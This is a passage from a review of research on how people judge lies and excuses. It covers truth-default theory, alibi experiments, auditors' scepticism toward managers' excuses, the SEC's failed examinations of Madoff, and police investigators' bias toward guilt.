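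The two sides have since compared their theories in a joint article, *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024). The 2014 article also offers a reasonable defence of truth-default theory. It names five triggers in advance, so a researcher can introduce one, leave it out for a comparison group and see whether suspicion follows. If visible motives had made no difference to belief, the theory would have been wrong about motives. Clare's method of collecting people's thoughts before mentioning honesty also helps, because it detects suspicion without relying on the final verdict.

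The complaint still applies when a named trigger fails. If a warning or a contradiction raises no suspicion, then according to the theory it was too weak to pass the threshold, but nobody can measure a trigger's strength except by its effect. Truth-default theory can explain afterward that the empty inbox was too weak a trigger for the colleague's office, but it couldn't have predicted this.

ALIED only partly avoids this problem. Street admits that it doesn't specify which general beliefs people will use when several apply. For example, the colleague is a friend, an office worker with a deadline and someone who has been late before, and each description suggests a different expectation. A researcher who can choose among these descriptions after seeing the verdict can explain almost any result. Both theories are easiest to test when experimenters set the trigger or the expected share of lies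 beforehand.

### Does distrust make people worse judges?

Levine and Street both expect suspicious people to doubt more speakers, but Stel and colleagues reported that distrust makes people doubt the wrong ones. Ninety-three students watched eight short interviews with people who had or had not stolen $100. Some students narrowed their eyes while watching, which was meant to make them distrustful, and others opened their eyes wide. On a seven-point scale of deceitfulness, the students with narrowed eyes rated truth-tellers 4.15 and liars 3.27, while those with wide eyes rated truth-tellers 3.27 and liars 4.22.

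Levine's suggestion that the speakers were unusual can't fully explain these figures, because both groups watched the same eight interviews and the wide-eyed students judged them accurately. The second experiment is easier to doubt because it had only 54 students in six groups, and each student saw just one of four silent clips. Distrustful students rated truth-tellers at 5.31 and liars at 3.19, while students with no instructions about their eyes hardly distinguished between them.

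Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, answer Levine mainly by separating distrust from suspicion. A suspicious person is uncertain about someone's motives and looks for information, whereas a distrustful person already expects the motives to be bad. Levine's evidence that suspicion makes people better at judging lies and worse at judging truths therefore concerns a different state of mind from distrust. They add that many people think liars move their hands more, when on average liars move them less. Hand movements were mentioned by 27.8% of the participants, and relying on that sign could push a judge's accuracy below chance.

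The distinction between suspicion and distrust is useful, and it fits Levine's definition of suspicion as a suspended judgement. The hand movements are less convincing, since most participants didn't mention them and the effect was very large. Oddly, the two groups in the first experiment gave almost the same average rating across liars and truth-tellers, about 3.7. Narrowing their eyes had not made the students think worse of the speakers overall, though one would expect distrust to do at least that. Until someone repeats the finding with many more speakers and a plainer way of inducing distrust, Levine's evidence on suspicion is the safer guide to how doubt affects accuracy.

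### When expecting deception is the job

If Gilbert is right, an examiner who reads expense claims all day and knows that some are false still believes each one as she reads it, and has to reject the false ones afterwards. Training her to expect fraud would not stop her from believing them at first. She would accept more false claims when she was tired or in a hurry.

Under truth-default theory, her job acts as a constant warning, so she starts out suspicious. She would probably still lean towards belief, like the participants in the 1990 experiment. A long run of honest claims could return her to passive belief, until a duplicate receipt or a tip from a manager made her suspicious again. The theory does not predict how long this return to belief would take, or whether a warning that comes with the job wears off faster than one about a particular person.

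Under ALIED, her behaviour depends on the share of false claims she expects. If she expects 5%, she will mostly believe people despite her job title. If she expects 60%, she will lean towards disbelief, and she will raise many false alarms if that estimate is too high. In either case, a bank record should outweigh her expectations.

Truth-default theory and the Adaptive Lie Detector account (ALIED) differ most over a weak excuse that the examiner can't check. Suppose a man claims for a hotel in Leeds on a night when his calendar puts him in Paris, and says he forgot to update the calendar. According to truth-default theory, this may leave the examiner without enough evidence to call him a liar, and her suspicion will fade as other claims arrive. According to ALIED, she falls back on what she expects of people who file such claims, and if she expects most of them to be lying, she turns him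 down.

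## What happens when a speaker explains a contradiction?

When the examiner asks the man about the hotel in Leeds, she gets an explanation to consider, but asking may by itself make her believe him more. In experiments going back to the 1980s, people who questioned a speaker, or watched someone else do so, came to think the speaker more honest but got no better at telling lies from truths. This is called the probing effect, where a "probe" can be a question about whether a statement is true or just a request to say more.

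### Why questioning makes people more believable

In 1989, Buller and colleagues studied 148 conversations and found that speakers who faced probing questions talked for longer, paused more and stumbled over their words more often. The listeners who asked those questions still rated their speakers as more honest than other listeners did. The correlation between probing and belief was 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A similar study in 1991 found a correlation of 0.57.

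Levine and McCornack, in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* (2001), tested three explanations for why speakers seem more honest when they are questioned. The most popular, behavioural adaptation, was that speakers notice that someone doubts them and try to look more honest. But six of the nine changes in behaviour that earlier studies had linked to probing should have made speakers look less honest, because people associate behaviours such as pauses and stumbles with lying.

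Another possible explanation was the listener's confidence in spotting lies. People in close relationships tend to become surer that they could catch their partner lying, and also more inclined to believe the partner. Asking questions might have the same effect on a listener within a few minutes. The remaining explanation was a heuristic, or mental shortcut. Roughly, people may treat an answer as tested because someone questioned it, without considering whether the question tested anything.

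To separate these explanations, Levine and McCornack needed speakers who behaved identically whether or not anyone questioned them. They had 17 students fill in a short attitude questionnaire, then changed two of each student's four answers. In a filmed interview, the students had to defend all four, so half of what they said was false. After each answer, the interviewer asked them to say a little more about their reasons. The researchers picked eight of these exchanges, four true and four false, and edited them into four versions:

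- The interviewer asks the original, neutral question.
- The interviewer says "I don't think you really circled that" and then asks for more.
- The interviewer says the answer sounds reasonable and then asks for more.
- The interviewer asks nothing, and the speaker's answer runs straight on into the explanation.

Each of 337 people watched one version. They judged the speakers more honest when there was a question. The speakers said and did the same things in every version, so adaptation can't explain the difference. The results did not fit the confidence explanation either. A second study, with 136 people, gave ambiguous results on the shortcut explanation, and a third, with 143, supported it.

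The shortcut explanation therefore held up, but its support comes mostly from one experiment. *Behavioral adaptation in deceptive transactions fact or fiction* (1996) had already defended behavioural adaptation against an earlier critique, and adaptation may still add to the effect in live conversation. The results from the edited films also have another possible explanation. In the version without a question, the speaker seems to justify an answer that nobody has challenged. If viewers find that suspicious, the other speakers may have seemed more honest only by comparison.

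Later work also casts some doubt on shortcuts as a general explanation for belief. When people judge the same speaker several times during a statement, they become less inclined to believe the speaker. Some researchers took this to mean that listeners begin with shortcuts and then think more carefully. Street and Masip, in *The source of the truth bias*, confirmed that the decline came from the judges rather than the speakers' behaviour, but three of their experiments found evidence against the shortcut explanation. Their experiments concern truth bias in general, so they don't refute a shortcut specific to questioning.

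### Questioning by people who expect lies

If questioning makes trusting people more trusting, it might make distrustful people more distrustful. Bond, Malloy and colleagues tested this with prison inmates, whom they expected to lean towards disbelief. Inmates and people from outside prison took part in pairs. One member of each pair watched a video and lied or told the truth to the other. The listener secretly signalled a first verdict with a thumb up or down, asked questions and then judged again.

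The inmates relied on shortcuts more than the other participants did. When they used shortcuts, questioning made them more likely to believe the speaker, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The effect therefore isn't limited to trusting students, though the result covers only the inmates' shortcut judgements. The conversations were live, so the speakers could also have changed their behaviour in response to the questions.

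None of these studies tests an excuse, because the listeners had no evidence against the speaker that needed explaining. The researchers varied whether anyone asked a question, not how good the answer was. The studies are relevant to one small part of the office incident. If a manager had asked the colleague in front of everyone whether she was sure she had sent the figures, the others might have trusted her more after hearing "yes, on Friday", even though her answer added nothing. This applies to questioning in general, but Levine notes that strategic questioning, which uses questions chosen to draw out useful information, can improve accuracy.

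### Suspects who change their alibi

Research on alibis comes closer to the problem because the contradiction is explicit. An alibi is a suspect's claim to have been somewhere else when a crime took place. If the suspect later gives a different alibi, at least one of the two must be wrong.

In a 2005 dissertation, *Changing your alibi*, Culhane asked police officers, students who planned to join the police, and other students to judge nine alibi statements. Some stayed the same and others became stronger or weaker. In one kind of change, a suspect who at first had no witness later produced one. All three groups preferred unchanged alibis, even to those that had become stronger. When participants read interrogation transcripts instead, they were also less likely to think a suspect guilty if his alibi had stayed the same.

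Culhane and Hosch, in *Changed Alibis* (2012), reported three such experiments, with 350, 211 and 423 participants, and again found that people preferred unchanged alibis. Crozier, Strange and Loftus (2017), in *Memory Errors in Alibi Generation*, give the average ratings on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 9 (very good). Unchanged alibis scored 6.59, those that became stronger 3.18 and those that became weaker 3.01. Changed alibis were therefore rated more than three points lower, and better support for the new version made little difference.

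These participants accepted explanations far less readily than people in the office did, partly because a crime suspect has an obvious motive to lie and has already been accused. In truth-default theory, both are triggers for suspicion, and both were present before participants heard the alibi. People are sceptical of alibis even when the story never changes. In an earlier experiment by Olson and Wells, an alibi backed by security video and a stranger's word scored only 7.4 out of 10 for believability.

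Reynolds (2010), in *The Impact Of Alibi Change On Verdict Decision*, varied the explanation for a suspect's change of alibi. Each of 107 participants read one of four accounts of a robbery. The suspect kept to one alibi in the "same" version and changed it in the "self", "police" and "lied" versions, which each gave a different reason for the change. Overall, 51% of participants thought the suspect guilty. Changing the alibi led to more guilty verdicts in the "self" and "lied" versions, but not in the "police" version.

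If the labels mean what they seem to, suspects who corrected their own mistake did worse than suspects whose mistake the police uncovered. But with about 27 people per version, a few different verdicts could have changed the pattern.

Reynolds was surprised to find that more trusting participants were also more likely to convict. One possible reason is that people who readily trust others trust the police and the witnesses as well as the suspect, which can count against the accused. In the office, the client's message did not accuse anyone, so people could believe both the client and the colleague.

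### A lie, a mistake and a mistress

Nieuwkamp, Horselenberg and van Koppen (2016) tested different excuses in more detail in *A Lie and a Mistress*. They recruited 150 adults, mainly through friends and acquaintances and at a Belgian dance school. Participants read that someone had stolen €5,000 from a restaurant at about 10:30 on a Monday night. One suspect was Mark, a 28-year-old who lived nearby with his wife and two children.

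Some participants read only one alibi, either that Mark had been helping his cousin move out of a flat or that he had been at a hotel with his mistress and had met the cousin by chance in the lobby. The cousin could confirm both stories. Other participants first read that Mark claimed to have been at work until about nine, but that his punch card showed he had left at 7:30. Oddly, he would have been free at the time of the burglary even if his claim were true. When the police confronted him, he said either that he had made a mistake or that he had lied, and then gave one of the two alibis.

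Participants rated how believable that alibi was, from 0 to 10:

| How Mark gave the alibi | Helping his cousin move | At a hotel with his mistress |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 5.62 | 3.73 |
| After admitting a lie | 3.34 | 5.35 |
| After admitting a mistake | 2.84 | 4.22 |

The ordinary story, that Mark was helping his cousin, was more believable than the embarrassing one, that he was having an affair, when he gave his alibi at once, but less believable after a first story had failed. Mark was believed almost as much when he lied to the police and then admitted to an affair as when he told the ordinary story from the start. He was believed least when he had misremembered his evening and then said he was helping his cousin.

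Nieuwkamp and colleagues suggest that an affair gives a married man an understandable reason to lie about where he was. The new alibi then explains both the earlier lie and the missing hours, whereas he would have no reason to hide that he was carrying boxes. Participants believed the affair alibi less when Mark gave it at once, even though it was just as embarrassing, so a tendency to believe embarrassing admissions can't be the whole explanation.

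The affair also helped after a mistake, which is harder to explain because there was no lie to account for. Perhaps participants doubted that a man would forget a recent night at a hotel with his mistress, and assumed the "mistake" was a lie to hide the affair. If so, they may have forgiven a lie that Mark never admitted to.

After Mark admitted lying, participants found the story about a mistress more believable than the one about a house move, even though they thought the mistress story was easier to make up (3.72 against 1.50 out of 10). A guilty man could have used the same excuse, so its success here doesn't show that participants were good at recognising a true one.

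### Do people prefer a liar to someone who forgot?

Crozier and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people tolerate a lie better than a mistake. The table seems to support this, but the comparison has a problem, because participants rated Mark's first story after learning about the punch card and before learning whether he had lied or made a mistake. At that point, the two groups should have given about the same score.

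The published averages imply that admitting a lie did Mark no more good, on average, than admitting a mistake. Participants who later read about a lie gave an average of 3.92 across both ratings and about 4.35 on the second. Those who later read about a mistake gave 3.09 and about 3.53. Assuming the groups were of equal size, their first ratings must have averaged about 3.5 and 2.7, so both rose by nearly 0.9. The "lie" group was more generous from the beginning, presumably by chance.

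The test of whether the embarrassing alibi helped more after a lie than after a mistake was inconclusive (p = 0.084, when the researchers required less than 0.05), although the published summary states that it did. The researchers acknowledge that the reason Mark changed his story may not matter much. He did fare better after a lie on one other measure: participants thought less of the evidence for his second story than of the evidence for his first, and the drop was larger after a mistake.

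The experiment is better evidence that the content of an excuse matters. Belief rose clearly when Mark's second story was the affair, but did not change reliably when it was the house move. This result needs to be replicated, because earlier studies of embarrassing alibis had mixed results. One found them more believable than ordinary alibis, and two found no difference. It seems that people can forgive a lie when they understand the motive, and that they give no special leniency to an honest mistake. It is still unclear whether they would generally rather hear "I lied" than "I forgot".

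Nine in ten participants also said they would need further evidence before believing Mark. The physical evidence they most often asked for was camera footage, which only about 2% of people who give an alibi say they could supply.

### Honest people contradict themselves too

A changed alibi is weaker evidence against a suspect if innocent people often change theirs. Olson and Charman tested whether they do by asking undergraduates to account truthfully for four periods, two from three days earlier and two from 14 weeks earlier. The students then had 48 hours to check their alibis, and they had to correct 36% of them. That figure includes cases in which only the supporting evidence was wrong, but naming the wrong witness would also look bad to the police.

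Strange, Dysart and Loftus (2014), in *Why Errors in Alibis Are Not Necessarily Evidence of Guilt*, asked 70 students to imagine they were suspects and to describe a six-hour period three weeks earlier. A week later, after looking for evidence, the students described it again. Only 53% of the details stayed the same. One student first gave a full account of her first day in a new job, including the doughnuts she bought on the way home, but then discovered that the job had started a week later.

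Students made the most mistakes about time, and 44% were wholly inconsistent about when things had happened, compared with 19% about where they had been. Their confidence at the first session did not predict whether their story would change.

Strange and colleagues could not check what the students had actually done, and assumed that the second account was more accurate. In *The Fallacy of an Airtight Alibi*, researchers avoided this problem by using a phone app to record the locations of 51 adults every ten minutes for a month. A week after the recording ended, the participants were asked where they had been at particular times and chose from four places. They were wrong 36% of the time, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing.

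People seldom form detailed memories of an ordinary afternoon, and they tend to fill the gaps with what they usually do. Police questioning can make this worse because it usually starts from the time of the crime. Crozier and colleagues describe an experiment by Leins and Charman in which people recalled an alibi correctly in 45% of cases when given a place as a reminder, but in only 13% when given a time.

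Many police officers interpret such errors as lies. In a survey that Strange and colleagues cite, 81% of law enforcement respondents agreed that a suspect whose alibi changes has probably lied. They made some allowance for forgetting over time. Nearly all thought a mistake about the previous ten minutes was extremely unlikely, but 28% thought mistakes were likely after a week.

Ronald Cotton mistakenly gave detectives a false alibi. He said he had been out with friends on the night of a rape, but he had confused two weekends and had been asleep on his mother's couch. A jury convicted him, largely because the victim had wrongly identified him, and DNA evidence later cleared him. Crozier and colleagues point out that innocent people who notice this kind of error must either keep a false alibi or correct it and look dishonest.

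A careful liar can avoid having to explain a contradiction by preparing one story and repeating it. Sauerland (2017) observes that people who evaluate alibis seem to value consistency most, although it does little to distinguish true accounts from false ones.

People may be more forgiving of an alibi when they have just had to produce one themselves. A column in Blue Line, a Canadian magazine for police, describes an experiment in which Olson and Wells had some participants give their own alibi before judging a suspect's. These participants believed the suspect more than those who judged first. Surprisingly, it made no difference whether they had to account for a day three days ago or one 30 days ago, which should have been much harder. Perhaps they were more forgiving because they had imagined themselves under suspicion, rather than because they had found out how little they remembered.

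### From suspects to colleagues

Crozier and colleagues ask whether people judge memory errors as harshly outside legal settings, for example when an employer is deciding whether to fire someone. The alibi experiments can't settle this, because their participants had to give an immediate verdict on a stranger suspected of a crime. They had no friendship to protect and no need to work with the suspect afterwards. In the office, nobody had to reach a verdict on the colleague, and any suspicion had time to fade. Having a relationship with the speaker and not having to give a verdict should both make people more tolerant, although someone whose job is to check, such as an auditor, may behave more like the participants.

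The excuses also differ. In both of his explanations, "I made a mistake" and "I lied", Mark concedes that his first statement was false. The colleague blamed a machine for the contradiction, without conceding that she had said anything false, whether by lying or by misremembering. None of these alibi experiments tested an excuse like hers, although it may be the most useful kind for someone with something to hide.

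The experiments would apply more directly if she had admitted that she never sent the figures. She might have said that she had confused them with another file she sent that day. Honest people often make that mistake, but the alibi studies suggest that this explanation would do little for her credibility. Or she might have said that she lied because she had spent Friday at a hospital and didn't want to talk about it. If people respond to her as they did to Mark, that excuse could work fairly well, and her co-workers would probably feel too awkward to ask for proof.

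## Do auditors and investigators resist excuses better?

An auditor who heard the colleague's explanation would have to ask for the proof that her co-workers felt too awkward to request. Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether error or fraud has seriously distorted them. They often find figures that don't fit and hear managers explain why, so they can help show whether practice and a duty to ask protect people against bad excuses. Auditors do check more than the co-workers did, but in experiments a plausible excuse still makes them less sceptical. The US financial regulator accepted even implausible excuses from the fraudster Bernard Madoff for years.

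An examiner can go wrong by not suspecting anything, by suspecting something but not checking the explanation given, or by being reluctant to confront the person who gave it. A warning about fraud may make a trusting examiner suspicious, but it does little to help one who is already suspicious and dreads arguing with the client again.

### Why "I forgot" works

Accountants call a wrong or missing figure a misstatement. It counts as fraud only if someone intended it, so a manager's explanation can make the same figure look like a mistake rather than fraud. *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements* (Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle, 2024) reports two experiments on how managers hide their intent and whether auditors believe them.

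They distinguish excuses, which make a manager's conduct look unintentional, from justifications, which make it look appropriate. "I forgot" is an excuse, while "we leave out disputed bills until we settle them" is a justification. They also distinguish leaving information out from actively misrepresenting it. A manager who wants to hide a £400,000 bill that arrived in December could leave it out of the accounts or enter it with a January date. Forgetting would explain the missing bill well enough, but not the false date, because somebody had to type it.

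The managers in the first experiment seem to have reasoned in much the same way. A 2020 conference version of *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements* reports results from 58 managers who prepare financial reports and 108 professional auditors. The managers thought they could explain away an omission more easily than a misrepresentation, but only with an excuse. When they had left something out, most chose an excuse over a justification. The auditors then judged that excuse and found it more believable for an omission than for a misrepresentation, as the managers had expected. In the 2024 article, Hamilton and colleagues conclude that excuses made auditors less sceptical, particularly about omissions.

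In a related project, *Error or Fraud?*, Hamilton (2020) studied the earlier decision of how to commit the fraud. Auditors were less sceptical of a transaction that managers had left out than of one they had recorded wrongly. Managers preferred to leave transactions out because, according to the American Accounting Association's summary of the paper, they thought this would look less deliberate. A manager can therefore choose the fraud to suit the excuse before anyone has noticed a contradiction. An early version of the paper also had 58 managers and 108 auditors, so the two projects may have used the same people, and it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmation.

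The auditors' reaction was understandable, because people do forget bills, probably more often than they hide them. But dishonest managers know this too. Saying "I made a mistake" helped Mark, the burglary suspect in the alibi experiment, much less, at least when he followed it with an ordinary story. However, Mark was a suspect from the start, whereas asking about a missing bill is not an accusation, and forgotten paperwork is common in an accounts department.

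The fraud can also fail even if the auditor becomes less sceptical. She may believe "I forgot" and still look for other missing bills. If she finds six, all large and all from December, forgetting becomes a poor explanation.

### Looking for an explanation that makes sense

*It Doesn't Make Sense* (Xu and Yang, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 auditors in New Zealand, nearly all from the four largest accounting firms, about times when they had been sceptical. It describes what they did as a search for a plausible explanation. An auditor notices something odd and tries out interpretations until one fits, and then the search can stop. A false excuse can also be plausible, so it may end the search as effectively as the truth would.

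In one of the stories, an auditor was reviewing a private company's accounts and saw that employee costs were much higher than the year before. A junior colleague had already asked the client about it and been told that the company had paid its general manager a bonus. The auditor asked for documentation, and when there was none, investigated further and discovered that the "bonus" was a loan, which the general manager had persuaded the company's accountant to put through the accounts. The junior colleague had noticed the right figure and asked the right person, but hadn't asked for evidence because managers do get bonuses and the answer seemed complete.

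A check can also fail because it tests the wrong claim. A first-year auditor who had to verify the collection of a small, museum-like trust completed every required test. The objects on the list were in the building, and the objects in the building were on the list. Out of curiosity, he also asked the curator where some of them had come from, and the curator didn't know. He told a senior colleague that something didn't feel right. Together they asked the chief executive and learned that some of the objects were on loan. The trust had been counting other people's property among its assets, and the tests had missed this because they checked only whether the objects existed, not who owned them.

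Most of the interviewees' stories ended with the auditor either confirming the client's explanation or proving it wrong. That is a better record than the office's, but it doesn't show how often auditors check, because the interviewers asked for stories about scepticism, and an auditor who never found out that an excuse was false couldn't report being fooled by it. Xu and Yang add that deadlines and budgets can cut the search short at any point.

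Auditors' expectations also affect how readily they believe a client. In *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, Payne and Ramsay (2005) led some professional auditors to expect a low risk of fraud and others a moderate or high one. Those expecting a low risk thought the client more truthful than did auditors who knew nothing about the risk, while those expecting a higher risk thought the client less truthful. However, senior auditors who learned that the risk was high were no more sceptical than those who knew nothing about it, and senior auditors were more trusting than junior staff overall.

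This seems at odds with the story of the bonus, in which the less experienced auditor took the client's word. But Payne and Ramsay measured how truthful auditors thought the client was, and an experienced auditor may well trust a client and still ask for the paperwork. Asking for the paperwork is more useful than distrust for catching a false excuse.

### Knowing better and letting it go

Some auditors don't question clients even when they don't believe them. Michael Ricci and Dan Rimkus studied how auditors react to clients who answer slowly, hand over disorganised evidence, make themselves hard to reach or become aggressive. According to the University of Florida's *Uncooperative clients can undermine audit quality* (2025), auditors in their studies, especially young ones, recognised that such clients were riskier but scrutinised them less.

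Experienced managers in client companies seem to know this. In one of the four studies, managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative. They expected this to look suspicious but also to deter auditors, in which case they would hardly need an excuse.

These auditors had stopped assuming that the client was honest, and no explanation had restored that assumption. Ricci thinks they were anxious about following up. To an observer, though, they look much like auditors who believed the client, because they stop asking questions and leave the client's figure unchanged. A study that counts how many excuses people let pass will therefore include some that nobody believed. Truth-default theory explains little of this behavior, because it covers whether listeners believe a speaker, not whether they dare to act on their doubts.

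As a remedy, Ricci and Rimkus tested shielding auditors from direct contact with the uncooperative client. Shielded auditors still saw the client as riskier, but they no longer held back from investigating. Xu and Yang recommend nearly the opposite, that auditors spend more time at clients' premises, partly to observe body language, tone and hesitation. Levine's experiments on manner give little reason to value those signs. The museum auditor did learn something by talking to the curator, but he learned it from the content of the answers. A firm could have its auditors keep talking to clients this way and assign someone else to handle disputes.

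Some junior auditors do persist when a client disputes their findings. One of Xu and Yang's interviewees described a graduate who worked out that a client had recorded a large sum as wages still owed when, if anything, it had paid slightly in advance. The client tried to talk him out of it, but he marked the paydays on a calendar, counted the days to the end of the year and persisted until more senior people took up the issue.

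### What the rules require

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2025) has revised its fraud standard in response to worldwide scrutiny of auditors' role in detecting fraud. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

Several of its rules apply whether or not anything has made the auditor suspicious, which makes up for how rarely suspicion arises. Auditors must presume that there is a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue. At every company, they must also treat managers' ability to override its controls as a fraud risk, however honest the managers seem. And they must make some of their tests unpredictable.

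When people in the company give inconsistent answers, the auditor "shall investigate the inconsistencies", whether the answers come from two managers or from, say, the finance director and the internal auditors. The rule doesn't specify how to investigate, and a tired auditor might think it enough to ask the same manager again. Two other provisions make that harder to defend. Auditors must not design their tests to favour evidence that supports management, and they must not use the difficulty of detecting fraud as a reason to accept "less than persuasive audit evidence".

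The US rule on analytical procedures has long dealt with excuses more directly. In these procedures, an auditor compares a figure in the accounts with what she would expect from other information, such as last year's total. If she finds a significant unexpected difference, she may ask management about it, but under Auditing Standard 2305 she should ordinarily corroborate the answer with other evidence. The junior auditor in New Zealand should, by that rule, have asked for proof of the bonus as soon as the client mentioned it.

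Auditors treat documents more leniently. The previous international standard expressly allowed them to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The revised requirement no longer includes that permission, but auditors still don't have to run tests designed to uncover forgeries. They must investigate further only if something makes them believe that a document may not be authentic. This rule is close to a truth-default for documents. The IAASB's examples of triggers include duplicated serial numbers, an unexpected logo and an electronic file that someone edited after its supposed completion. The IAASB suggests follow-up steps such as asking management, confirming the document directly with a third party and consulting an expert. An auditor who only asks management is still relying on people who may have forged the document.

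The IAASB also gives examples of how to handle difficult managers. In one, the partner in charge of the audit brings in more experienced people to deal with them and reports the problem to the company's board. This resembles the shielding that Ricci and Rimkus tested, but it depends on a junior auditor telling the partner about the problem.

Accepting an excuse can also keep some of these protections from applying. An auditor who finds a misstatement due to fraud must reconsider how far to rely on everything management has said and on the evidence collected so far. If a manager persuades her that he forgot, she treats the misstatement as an error, and that duty doesn't arise.

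### Bernard Madoff and his examiners

Madoff ran a well-known stockbroking firm in New York and, alongside it, a secretive investment business. He said he invested clients' money in shares and in options, which give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. The trades were fictitious. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones, until he confessed in December 2008.

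Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told a Senate committee what he had found as Inspector General, the internal watchdog, of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 1992, the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff and had conducted three examinations and two investigations of his business. In two of the examinations, staff caught Madoff in contradictions, then either disregarded them or simply asked him about them and accepted his answers at face value, even when these were implausible.

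The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) covers those two examinations in detail. A team from Washington carried out one, mainly in 2004, and a team from the New York office carried out the other, mainly in 2005. These are some of the contradictions they came across:

| Subject | What Madoff said | What it clashed with | A check that nobody made |
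|---|---|---|---|
| Number of advisory clients | None, then four, then "closer to 15" | His own earlier answers | Contacting the clients on a list that the examiners had |
| Options | He had stopped using them after January 2004 | Press articles and a complaint about his strategy | Asking the funds that invested with him |
| Who decided on trades | He only carried out clients' orders | Written authorisations that left the decisions to him | Asking the clients |
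| Where trades went through | Barclays handled them for his brokers in London | A reply from Barclays that his new account had no recent activity | Asking Barclays' British affiliate |

The New York examiners noticed that Madoff's number of clients kept changing and wrote a memorandum about it. Their questions about options seem to have ended when he told them he no longer used any. They also couldn't work out how his trades were carried out, and a supervisor told them to confirm the details. One examiner recalled that Madoff was "somewhat vague" about this, but they relied on what he told them.

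The reply from Barclays was less conclusive than it looks in the table, because the bank also mentioned that a British affiliate had a trading relationship with a Madoff company. That relationship was a possible innocent explanation, so Madoff didn't have to offer one. Nobody wrote to the affiliate, which was the way to test it. Kotz adds that the official who received the reply saw no need to follow it up, and that the examiners working under him testified that they never saw the reply.

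SEC staff came close to making a decisive check on Madoff several times. In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), an independent body whose records would have shown which shares he held, but they got the records from Madoff instead. In 2004 the Washington team drafted a letter asking another independent body for trading data but never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review. In 2006 investigators questioned Madoff, who attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. He also gave them his DTC account number. "I thought it was the end game, over", he said later, according to the Royal Gazette. He expected the investigators to call DTC on the Monday, and was astonished when they didn't.

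All three kinds of failure contributed. The examiners were suspicious from the start, but mostly of front-running, in which a broker profits by trading ahead of clients' orders. Front-running requires real trades, so staff could suspect Madoff of it and still presume that his trades existed. According to CBS News' *Madoff Thought SEC Was in the Dark*, Madoff had the impression that a Ponzi scheme "never entered the SEC's mind".

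That can't be true of everyone at the SEC. Kotz's testimony includes a 2005 complaint titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme highly likely. The staff who received the complaint were sceptical of it almost immediately. Kotz told the senators that many people "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme" (The Washington Times, 2009). They had considered the idea and rejected it, which is an active judgement and not the truth-default.

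The failure to check is the clearest of the three, because someone outside Madoff's firm could have answered the question at the end of each row of the table. Some of those checks would have required confrontation. The New York team feared legal liability if they contacted the funds that invested with Madoff, and the Washington team may have worried about disrupting his business. Madoff also became angry when examiners asked for certain documents, much like the uncooperative clients in Ricci and Rimkus's research.

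Genevievette Walker-Lightfoot, a lawyer at the SEC, also warned in 2004 that Madoff's information did not add up, and she suggested questions to ask him. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC lawyer raised Madoff concerns but was rebuffed*, her superiors told her to concentrate on something else.

The examinations then helped Madoff deceive others. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined him and found nothing, which reassured some of them. This resembles the probing effect, although investors had better reason than the participants in those experiments to assume that the questioning had tested something.

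The Inspector General's staff already knew about the fraud when they reviewed the examinations, and contradictions always look more telling in hindsight. SEC examiners must meet many firms whose muddled answers have an innocent explanation. But hindsight doesn't explain everything, because several private firms with no power to demand documents saw the same warning signs at the time and decided not to invest. Credulity was one cause among several, since the teams were also inexperienced, planned badly and did not understand how Madoff's trades were supposed to work. Kotz found no evidence that anyone's financial or personal connection to Madoff had influenced the examinations.

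Several of the review's 37 recommendations concern corroboration, such as contacting clients and verifying a sample of trades with an independent third party. The experts who reviewed the examinations also thought that examiners should learn to interpret agitation, secrecy and anger. Research on police officers gives some reason to doubt that this would help.

### The opposite error

In 1999 Saul Kassin and Christina Fong trained some people in the Reid technique, which teaches police to spot signs of lying, and then showed them taped interviews with suspects who denied a mock crime. *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One* (Kassin, Meissner and Norwick, 2005) reports that the trained group was less accurate than an untrained group and more confident.

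In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) compared 49 experienced investigators with students, some of whom had training. Neither training nor experience made people better at telling lies from truth, but both seemed to make them more likely to answer that the suspect was lying. The investigators therefore showed something like the lie-bias that Levine has never found in his own data. An innocent suspect with a true explanation would have had a worse chance of being believed by them than by the students.

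That result could mean that police officers tend to disbelieve people, or that they tend to think suspects guilty. Either tendency would lead them to reject a suspect's denial, so Kassin and colleagues used confessions to separate the two. They filmed prison inmates confessing to the crimes that had put them in prison and making up confessions to crimes they had not committed. Then 61 students and 57 investigators watched or listened to ten confessions, half of them false.

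| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| True confessions believed | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| False confessions believed | 46.1% | 67.1% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 6.21 | 7.35 |

The investigators believed more of the confessions than the students did, including two-thirds of the false ones, which suggests a bias towards guilt rather than a general distrust of people. Meissner and Kassin's results suggest that they would have doubted what a suspect said in his own defence, and excuses are nearly always offered in defence. FIU News' *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) describes research by Steve Charman in which officers who already thought a suspect guilty saw further evidence as more incriminating than it was.

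Among the investigators, those with more years in the job were less accurate and believed more false confessions, though the correlations were modest. In Payne and Ramsay's experiment, senior auditors were more trusting than their juniors. Experience may therefore make auditors more trusting and investigators more inclined to believe in guilt, perhaps because auditors spend their careers with clients who are mostly honest, and who pay them, while detectives spend theirs with people who are already suspected. Both tendencies may be reasonable at work. Most confessions that detectives hear may well be true, whereas half of those in the confession experiment were false.

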